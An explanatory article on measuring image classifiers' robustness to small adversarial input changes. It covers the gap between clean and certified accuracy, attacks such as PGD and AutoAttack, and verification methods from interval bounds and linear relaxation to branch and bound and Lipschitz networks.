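# Clean accuracy and certified accuracy: what the gap shows about a model's vulnerability to small input changes

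## What clean accuracy and certified accuracy measure

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a classification model labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the model labels correctly and for which a mathematical proof shows that no change to the input up to a stated size would change the label. Certified accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy, and for many neural networks it is far lower. A large gap may mean that changes too small for a person to notice would flip many of the model's answers. It may also mean that the model is more robust than the proof technique can establish.

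Most of this research concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, computes a score for each class (such as cat, truck or frog) and outputs the class with the highest score. Its developers train it on a training set of labelled images, then run it on a test set of separate labelled images. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark in this field, has 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. A model that classifies 9,500 of them correctly has a clean accuracy of 95%. Some authors call this "standard" or "natural" accuracy.

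### Small changes that flip the answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a deep network misclassify an image by adding a barely visible change, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe an image of an elephant that a network first labels correctly, then confidently labels a clock after a subtle alteration that a person might take for an imaging fault. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that adversarial changes take little computation to find but are rare among random disturbances unless the disturbance is large. A model can therefore do well on noisy photographs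 and still fail badly against a deliberate search for such changes.

To measure a model's vulnerability to small input changes, researchers first have to define "small." They use a perturbation set, which contains every version x′ of an image x within a distance ε, called the radius, of the original.

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, with each pixel value treated as one coordinate.

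For CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ radii are 2/255 and 8/255. Computers store colour as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 of these numbers (32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value). At a radius of 8/255, each number can move up or down by as much as eight levels, about 3% of the full range. The result usually looks like faint grain or mottling, which is easiest to see in plain areas such as sky. At 2/255 the change is normally invisible. With up to 17 permitted levels for each value at 8/255, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² different images around a single photograph. That number has nearly 3,800 digits, so nobody can test the images one by one.

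The usual radius depends on the dataset and the norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for the larger ImageNet images and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Accuracies at different radii or in different norms are not directly comparable. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But a change within that ℓ2 limit can move a single value by 127/255, which an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids.

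Keeping ε small is meant to ensure that every input in the set has the same correct label. Otherwise, a model could change its answer without making a mistake. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn every image into the same uniform gray, which no classifier can handle. The standard radii are far smaller, but even a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter the correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. From this small trial, they estimate that human accuracy under attack would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their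 original label. A modest share of the errors counted against models at this radius may therefore occur because the radius is too large to preserve the correct label.

### How an attack searches the set

Since nobody can try every alteration, an attack follows a trail. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the image, or from a random point near it, and computes how the model's loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value. It then moves every value a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. If the step has carried any value outside the permitted range, the attack pulls it back to the edge, which is the "projection". Then it repeats. In symbols, for the ℓ∞ norm,

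xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where L is the loss, α the step size and Π the projection back into the perturbation set.

The accuracy measured under attack depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand PGD at radius 8/255, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network classified 56.1% correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

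Many published defences were weaker than claimed because their inventors had not attacked them hard enough or had chosen poor settings for the attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack in response. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions, an attack that looks for the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer, and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For thirteen models, the accuracy was lower by more than ten percentage points.

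In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against one version of PGD and 0.00% against the other. They identify a numerical cause for such failures. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. A model with no robustness can therefore still score well against that attack.

### Four accuracies and their order

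Attacked accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack has searched the perturbation set. The goal is to know true robust accuracy, the share that the model classifies correctly everywhere in the set, including at points that attacks miss. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

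Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the same quantity. A certificate is a proof that no alteration in the perturbation set changes the model's answer on a given image, and a verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe the task as a minimisation in *SoK*, a survey of the field. The quantity to minimise over the set is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If the smallest margin is above zero for every rival, the model's answer is correct for every alteration in the set. A verifier rarely has to compute the exact minimum. It only has to prove that the minimum is positive, for instance by bounding the network's outputs or how fast its scores can change.

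A certificate establishes that a model's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues observe that if a model confidently calls a dog a cat, a certificate guarantees only that it will keep calling the dog a cat throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy also requires correctness, so it counts an image only if the model's answer matches the test label and a certificate covers it. In actual use, nobody has the label for a new image, so the certificate guarantees only stability.

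For one model, one test set and one perturbation set, the four figures always fall in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Attacked accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy because each image's perturbation set includes the unaltered image. Any image the model already misclassifies therefore also counts as an error under attack, and the attack can only add more errors.

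True robust accuracy cannot exceed attacked accuracy, because an image that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change survives every attack. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, as the model that fell from 89.48% to zero illustrates. Each better attack can lower attacked accuracy and bring it closer to true robust accuracy.

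Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy because a valid proof covers every alteration in the set, including ones that no attack has tried. Certificates that rely on random sampling hold only with a high chosen probability, so for them this limit has a small allowance for error. A verifier may fail to certify an image, Li and colleagues write, either because the image is not robust or because the method is too loose to prove that it is. A complete verifier would always determine which, given enough time. On large networks that time can be impractically long, so researchers use incomplete verifiers, which may return "unknown", or stop a complete one at a time limit.

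Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, describe true robust accuracy as lying between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The width of that range varies widely between networks. Croce and Hein attacked a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that came with a proof of at least 93.32% robust accuracy. The network kept 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points. In contrast, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report a CIFAR-10 network that keeps 72.41% under AutoAttack at 2/255 but has a certified accuracy of about zero, as their verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within its time limit. That network's true robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 72%.

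### Splitting the gap in two

The gap is clean accuracy minus certified accuracy, in percentage points, for one model at one radius. True robust accuracy sits between them, so one can subtract it and add it back:

clean − certified = (clean − true robust) + (true robust − certified)

The term clean − true robust is the boundary error, the share of images that the model classifies correctly but would misclassify after some small alteration. It is a property of the model. The term true robust − certified is the proof slack, the share of images that are robust but that the method failed to certify. Slack depends on the verifier as well as the network, so a better verifier can reduce it without changing the model.

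"Boundary error" comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced a training method named TRADES. They work with two classes and three probabilities. Natural error, R_nat, is the chance that the model gets an unaltered input wrong. Robust error, R_rob, is the chance that it gets at least one point within ε wrong. Boundary error, R_bdy, is the chance that it gets the input right while its decision boundary, the line where its answer switches, passes within ε. The three satisfy

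R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

Every input that counts towards robust error is either one the model already gets wrong (R_nat) or one it gets right until some alteration flips the answer (R_bdy). No input is both, so R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy. Clean accuracy is 1 − R_nat and true robust accuracy is 1 − R_rob, so the difference between them is R_bdy. The same holds with ten classes if the boundary is the edge of the region where the model gives the correct answer.

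The identity does not involve a verifier, so it does not include slack, and its R_rob term usually cannot be computed. However, attacked and certified accuracy put limits on the boundary error. It is at least clean minus attacked accuracy, since the attack flipped the model's predictions on those images, and at most clean minus certified accuracy, which is the whole gap. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports average accuracies of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack for 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at 8/255. The boundary error of these models therefore averages at least 34 points, even though their developers set out to make them robust.

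### An example with two models

Two hypothetical models are tested on the same 1,000 images with the same radius, attack and verifier. Model A classifies 950 images correctly. Of those, it still classifies 600 correctly under attack, and the verifier certifies 300. Model B classifies 850 correctly, of which 730 remain correct under attack and 700 are certified.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
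| Wrong before any alteration | 50 images | 150 images |
| Right, but the attack flips the answer | 350 images | 120 images |
| Survives the attack, no certificate | 300 images | 30 images |
| Right, with a certificate | 300 images | 700 images |
| Gap | 65 points | 15 points |
| Boundary error | 35 to 65 points | 12 to 15 points |
| Proof slack | 0 to 30 points | 0 to 3 points |

The uncertainty all comes from the images that survive the attack without a certificate. Model A has 300 of them. If all 300 are robust, A's boundary error is 35 points, from the 350 images that the attack flipped, and the other 30 points of its gap are slack. If none are robust, its boundary error is the full 65-point gap. Model B has only 30 such images, so its boundary error is between 12 and 15 points.

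Model A is ten points more accurate than Model B on ordinary images, but its true robust accuracy is at most 60%, while Model B's is at least 70%. Model B is therefore more robust on these images, however the ones that were neither certified nor flipped by the attack are resolved. That conclusion depends on attacked accuracy. If the attack had flipped only 50 of Model A's images and left 900 correctly classified, with 300 certified as before, the gap between clean and certified accuracy would still be 65 points. But the boundary error could be as low as 5 points, and Model A might well be more robust than Model B.

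A small gap can also be misleading. If Model A misclassified the 350 images that the attack flipped even without the attack, and was otherwise unchanged, its clean accuracy would fall from 95% to 60% and its gap from 65 points to 30, but no image would be more robust. The gap includes only images that the model classifies correctly before any change to the input, so it can shrink because the model gets fewer images right.

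The limiting case is a model that gives the same answer to every image, so that every answer can be certified at any radius. On CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the test set, such a model has 10% clean accuracy, 10% certified accuracy and a gap of zero. Zhang and colleagues give a two-class example with a natural error of one half and a boundary error of zero. This also happens in practice. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned to predict one fixed class for every input, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. A useless model can therefore have a gap of zero, so the gap means little unless clean and certified accuracy are reported with it.

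## Certificates that bound a network's outputs

Verifiers usually certify an image by computing a lower bound on the margin between the correct class and each rival over the whole perturbation set. The image is certified if the bound is positive for every rival. If a bound is zero or less, the image may still be robust, because the true minimum margin may be well above the bound. Each robust image that goes uncertified for this reason adds to the proof slack.

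Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with ReLUs (rectified linear units). A linear layer maps a list of numbers v to Wv + b, where W holds the learned weights and b a learned offset for each output. Each output z then goes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each of these units is called a neuron. A final linear layer produces the class scores, so a verifier can subtract the rival's row of weights from the correct class's row and treat the margin as the network's only output.

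A tiny margin with a single input is enough to compare the main methods:

m(x) = c + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1

Here c is a positive constant, and the two ReLUs are separate neurons that feed the output with weights +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel at every x, so the margin is always c and no allowed change can flip the answer. A trained network is unlikely to contain an exact duplicate like this, but many of its neurons respond to the same pixels and partly cancel, which causes the same difficulty.

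### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

As the input varies within the perturbation set, some neurons always receive a positive number (active), some always receive a negative one (inactive), and some switch between the two (unstable). Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a single linear function, and standard software can quickly find its minimum under linear constraints. But with n unstable neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of states to check.

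*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program of the same name and applied it to networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The program proved several properties of these networks because it could ignore many of the ReLUs and split the problem only when it had to. Even so, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) notes that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change for one input to a network of that size.

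Katz and colleagues also proved that the underlying question is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. The question is whether some input that meets given linear constraints produces an output that meets others, for instance one where a rival class wins. A proposed input is quick to check, since anyone can run the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, they translated a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three entries that are true/false variables or their negations, and the problem is to find values that make at least one entry in every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the negation of x is 1 − x, and a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

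y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. With n clauses, the values of y add up to n only if every clause holds.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra part to exclude them. The part given in the paper fails to exclude x = 0.5, but this is easy to fix. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Subtracting all the clause outputs from n and adding this expression for every variable gives a margin whose minimum over the whole box of inputs is zero if the formula has a solution and positive if it has none. A verifier that always decided robustness quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

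So unless that belief is wrong, a verifier that is fast on every network must sometimes fail to certify a robust input. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not establish whether the networks people train are hard to verify, or how much slack to expect on them.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε for every pixel value and carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the inputs v to a linear layer lie between l and u. Write μ = (l + u)/2 for the midpoints and r = (u − l)/2 for the half-widths. Then

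Wμ + b − |W|r ≤ Wv + b ≤ Wμ + b + |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The lower end comes from setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the output smallest. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its bounds are simply

ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(u) whenever l ≤ z ≤ u

The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Interval arithmetic loses precision because it treats the numbers in a layer as if they could vary independently. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a simple example. If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic subtracts the range [0, 1] from itself and returns [−1, 1].

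In the example, each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, so the lower bound on the margin is c + 0 − 1 = c − 1. No input reaches that value, because it would require x to be zero or less for the first ReLU and exactly 1 for the second.

Interval bounds also depend on how a network computes its function. Baader, Mirman and Vechev give two networks that compute exactly the same function, with outputs from 0 to 1 on the inputs they consider. Interval bounds give that exact range for one network and 0 to 1.5 for the other. Two models can therefore give the same answer to every input, and have the same true robust accuracy, while one has a larger gap between clean and certified accuracy. In the running example, deleting both neurons leaves the constant c, for which the interval bound is exact.

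### Linear relaxation

A more precise approach bounds each neuron by straight lines that depend on its input, so that contributions from the same source can cancel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced a widely used version named CROWN. If the input z to an unstable neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope λ. Active and inactive neurons need no approximation, since the ReLU equals z across the whole range for active neurons and zero for inactive ones. Linear layers need none either, so the verifier substitutes Wv + b directly.

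CROWN works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line. That leaves a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, and the procedure repeats until only the pixels remain. The margin is then at least a·x′ + d for every altered image x′, where a is a list of coefficients and d a constant. Over an ℓ∞ set of radius ε around x, the minimum of this expression is

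a·x + d − ε‖a‖₁

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For an ℓ2 set, their Euclidean length takes its place. The ranges l and u for each neuron come from running the same procedure on the earlier layers. In 2018 this took about one minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

In the example, both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. The first neuron has a positive weight and gets the lower line. The second gets the upper one:

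m(x) ≥ c + λx − (x + 1)/2 = c − 0.5 + (λ − 0.5)x

The lowest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is c − 0.5 − |λ − 0.5|. Verifiers typically set λ to 0 or 1, according to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023). Either choice gives c − 1 here, which is no better than the interval bound. Setting the slope λ to 0.5 gives c − 0.5. Any slope from 0 to 1 yields a valid bound, so a verifier can adjust the slopes step by step to raise the bound and stop at any point without risking a false certificate. The α in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to these optimised slopes.

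A verifier can impose both lower bounds, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, along with the upper line, instead of choosing one lower line. The three lines enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU. The verifier then minimises the margin over these regions by linear programming. In the example, the triangle relaxation also gives c − 0.5. At x = 0 it allows the first neuron to output 0 and the second to output 0.5, although both actually output 0.

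The first certified defences, published in 2018, used similar bounds in training. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang) used semidefinite programming, which is related to linear programming but more expressive, and its method handled only networks with one hidden layer. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter) used a linear relaxation that extended to several layers. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) later showed that Wong and Kolter's algorithm becomes CROWN if it chooses the slopes adaptively. Developers still train networks against such bounds, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the loose interval bounds currently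 give the best results in this training.

### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation loses precision only at unstable neurons, whereas interval bounds also lose it in the linear layers. Branch and bound removes the instability one neuron at a time. The verifier first computes a quick lower bound on the margin, usually by linear relaxation. If the bound is not positive, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two branches, one where that neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The neuron is exactly linear in each branch, so the bounds tighten. The verifier closes any branch whose bound is positive and splits the others again. It stops when every branch is closed, which certifies the image, or when it finds a real adversarial example. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) also describes Reluplex as a branch-and-bound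 method, which creates two new problems for each ReLU it splits.

In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough. For x ≥ 0, both neurons output x, so the margin is c + x − x = c. For x ≤ 0, both output zero, so the margin is again c.

Splitting a deep network is more complicated because the condition applies to a hidden neuron and does not divide the set of images into two boxes. Plain bound propagation cannot make full use of such conditions, so earlier verifiers used slow linear-programming software for them. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) adds each condition to the bound with an adjustable weight β.

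In the example, x ≥ 0 in the branch where the first neuron is active, so x is at least x − βx for any weight β ≥ 0. Over the original range from −1 to 1, the lowest value of x − βx is −|1 − β|, which rises to zero at β = 1. The second neuron's input is therefore never negative in this branch, so that neuron must also be active and the bound is exactly c.

Like the slopes, the β values can be optimised on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues report that their method runs up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming. The method is used in α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2021, a competition for neural network verifiers.

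The three methods give these results for two values of c:

| Method | Lower bound | c = 0.75 | c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | c − 1 | −0.25, not certified | −0.75, not certified |
| Linear relaxation, best slope | c − 0.5 | 0.25, certified | −0.25, not certified |
| Split at x = 0 | c | 0.75, certified | 0.25, certified |

Suppose a model classifies every test image correctly, with a margin of this form on each, where c is 0.75 for half of the images and 0.25 for the other half. Its certified accuracy is 0% with intervals, 50% with the best linear relaxation and 100% with branch and bound, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy is 100, 50 or 0 points for the same model. The model's boundary error is zero in all three cases, so any gap is entirely proof slack.

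Branch and bound is complete because a linear relaxation is exact once every neuron has a fixed state. However, the number of branches can double with each split. If the verifier stops early, the lowest bound among its branches is still valid, so it works as an incomplete verifier. In practice, time limits and rounding errors affect how many images it certifies.

### What intervals can never prove

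A better choice of weights can make a network easier to verify, as the pair of networks with equal outputs illustrates. Several theorems concern how far this can go. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. Neighbouring points are two units apart, so a classifier can be robust around all three at every radius below 1, and a network with one hidden layer achieves this. But there is no ReLU network for which interval bounds prove this robustness at every radius below 1.

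A network that is robust at every radius below 1 has to switch classes exactly at −1 and 1. Its output changes sign at those points, so it is zero at both. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network gives the same output at both ends of an interval, then the interval bounds for some strictly smaller interval inside it include that output. For some radius below 1, the computed range around the point 0 therefore contains zero, and the proof fails even though the network is robust there.

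The second theorem covers smaller radii, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points are two units apart and have alternating labels. For a radius α of at most 1, interval bounds cannot prove any one-hidden-layer network robust once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points at a radius of 0.5.

The first theorem shows that some slack is unavoidable as the radius approaches half the distance between classes. At smaller radii, interval bounds can be tight enough to certify a network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for every continuous function on a bounded region, and every tolerance δ, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds that are within δ of the true range on every box. In the three-point problem, for any one radius below 1, a suitable function stays a fixed distance from zero, so a small enough δ gives a network that intervals can certify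 at that radius. However, no single network can be certified this way at every radius below 1.

So a large gap under interval bounds need not come from the task or from the function that the model computes. In principle, another network could compute almost the same function with almost no slack in its bounds. But the 2019 construction covers the space of possible inputs with a grid, which becomes impractically large for images with thousands of pixel values, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves that no efficient general construction exists. The theorem also leaves open whether ordinary training could find such a network for a particular dataset.

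### The barrier for one neuron at a time

Salman and colleagues put the existing linear relaxation methods that treat each ReLU separately into one framework and proved that none can give a better bound than the triangle relaxation solved to optimality. The same limit applies to methods that solve the dual problem, another standard way to get lower bounds. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, they solved the triangle relaxation to optimality for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 years of processor time spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines.

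One of their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Its clean accuracy was 96.67%. Wong and Kolter's fast algorithm certified 28.66% of the test images, and the best possible relaxation of this kind certified 38.41%. A complete verifier with a one-hour limit certified 65.63% and found adversarial examples showing that true robust accuracy was at most 83.75%. Therefore, at least 27 points of the 58-point gap between clean accuracy and the optimal relaxation's certified accuracy were slack that no relaxation of this kind could remove. At least 13 points were boundary error, and the remaining 18 could be either.

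The barrier lowers certified accuracy far less on some networks. When Salman and colleagues trained the same architecture at the same radius with Wong and Kolter's method, the complete verifier finished on every image and found a true robust accuracy of 85.55%. The optimal relaxation certified 82.76%, less than three points lower. The theorem limits what these methods can prove about a given network, but the gap between that limit and true robust accuracy depends on the network's weights.

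The barrier also applies only to methods that treat a ReLU as a function of the single number it receives. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it by accounting for the separate inputs that are combined into that number, while still relaxing one neuron at a time.

Could a cleverly designed network make the triangle relaxation exact? For functions of a single input, often yes. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that networks exist for which it gives exact bounds on any convex function made of straight pieces. With two inputs, the answer is no even for the larger of two numbers. The natural network computes max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1, and the triangle's upper line gives

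max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2

At x = y = 1 this bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Adding neurons or layers does not remove this error. Any finite network for this function has a point on the line x = y near which every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. Near that point, the network reduces to the simple form above, with the same kind of error.

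This theorem rules out exact bounds on every box, but certification does not require exact bounds. An image whose true margin never drops below 0.5 can still be certified if the bound is off by 0.01. The 2019 approximation theorem also holds for the triangle relaxation, which is more precise than intervals, so the error can in principle be made arbitrarily small. The impossibility of exact bounds therefore does not by itself explain a gap of many percentage points between clean and certified accuracy.

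### Relaxing many neurons together

In the running example, the triangle relaxation fails because it bounds the two neurons separately, whereas a multi-neuron relaxation bounds them jointly. Both neurons receive the same x, so their outputs are always equal, and a joint relaxation with this constraint gives the exact bound c. For max(x, y), a relaxation that bounds ReLU(x − y) jointly with y can include the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds on the unit square and lowers the bound from 1.5 to the correct value of 1.

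Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that joint bounds have a limit as well. They allow a relaxation to treat all the neurons of a layer together in the best possible way and still find networks on which it fails. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a shape in the plane that consists of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and two thin spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

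|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

from a point (u₁, u₂) of this shape. On the shape itself the value is never below 1. But a convex relaxation has to fill in the space between the tips of the spikes, which adds the point (1, 1), where the value is 0. Subtract 0.5 and read the result as a margin. The true minimum is 0.5, so the model is robust, while the relaxation cannot give a lower bound above −0.5.

Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers jointly does not remove the problem unless the relaxation spans the entire network, because extra layers that only pass their inputs along can separate the two parts. Mao and colleagues call this a universal convex barrier and have checked all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. For proof slack, the result means that no convex relaxation that spans less than the whole network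 can certify every robust input on every network. Like the 2017 hardness theorem, it proves that bad networks exist but gives no estimate of how often trained networks resemble them.

They also prove that two additions restore exactness. One is to rewrite the network, without changing its outputs on the inputs being verified, so that a whole-layer relaxation becomes exact. Rewriting is not always enough for relaxations that treat neurons separately, and max(x, y) is a counterexample. But the rewriting in the proof uses the exact minimum and maximum that the verifier is trying to find, so it doesn't make them easier to find. The other addition is to split the problem into cases, as branch and bound does. Branch and bound with whole-layer relaxations never needs more branches in the worst case than with single-neuron ones, and for one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer.

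Whether that saves time on real networks depends on how much computation each joint bound needs, which is much more than a CROWN pass needs. The verifier MN-BaB already combines limited multi-neuron bounds with branching. Kaulen and colleagues write that complete verifiers have improved considerably, but often still can't solve the harder cases with a reasonable amount of computation.

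## Certificates from Lipschitz limits and random noise

The verifiers described so far analyse a trained network separately around each image. Two other families of methods use a limit on how quickly a model's scores can change at any input. One builds the limit into the network's layers, and the other produces it by adding random noise to the input. Researchers have applied both to ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Both give guarantees in the ℓ2 norm, so radii in this section are ℓ2 unless marked otherwise.

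### A limit on how fast the scores can change

A model has a Lipschitz constant of L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

where F(x) is the list of class scores. An alteration of length 0.1 can then move the list of scores by a length of at most 0.1 × L.

To change the model's answer, an alteration has to wipe out the lead of the top class over some rival. The most efficient way is for the top score to fall by some amount t while the rival's score rises by t. The lead then shrinks by 2t, and the list of scores moves by a length of √2·t. So the lead shrinks by at most √2 times the distance that the scores move, and the answer cannot change within the radius

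R = (top score − runner-up score) / (√2 · L)

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image a score of 0.9 for cat, 0.5 for dog and less for every other class. The lead is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.4/1.414, or about 0.283. Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 models of this kind at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. This image has a certificate at the first two radii but not at the third. If L were 10, the same scores would give a radius of only 0.028. The calculation takes one run of the network.

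A large lead means little unless L is known. Chiron and colleagues point out that rescaling all the scores changes the lead and L by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56, a common type of deep network, gives the correct class a lead of 10.2 that drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

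### Why the layers' constants multiply badly

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so methods use an upper bound. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the network.

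For ordinary networks this bound is usually far too high. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, and the product is the true constant only if every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the bound is 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the true constant is still 1. A certificate based on the product would give a radius about a million times too small, and the whole shortfall would be proof slack.

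Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I, rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. A stack of orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the layers' constants.

The activations between the layers can still make the network respond less than the bound allows. A ReLU, for example, outputs zero for every negative input, which erases any change among them. Many Lipschitz networks therefore use functions that preserve distances locally, such as the absolute value or a function that sorts its inputs. Brau and colleagues report that networks built from sorting functions can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. ReLU networks can too, if each layer adds its result to its input.

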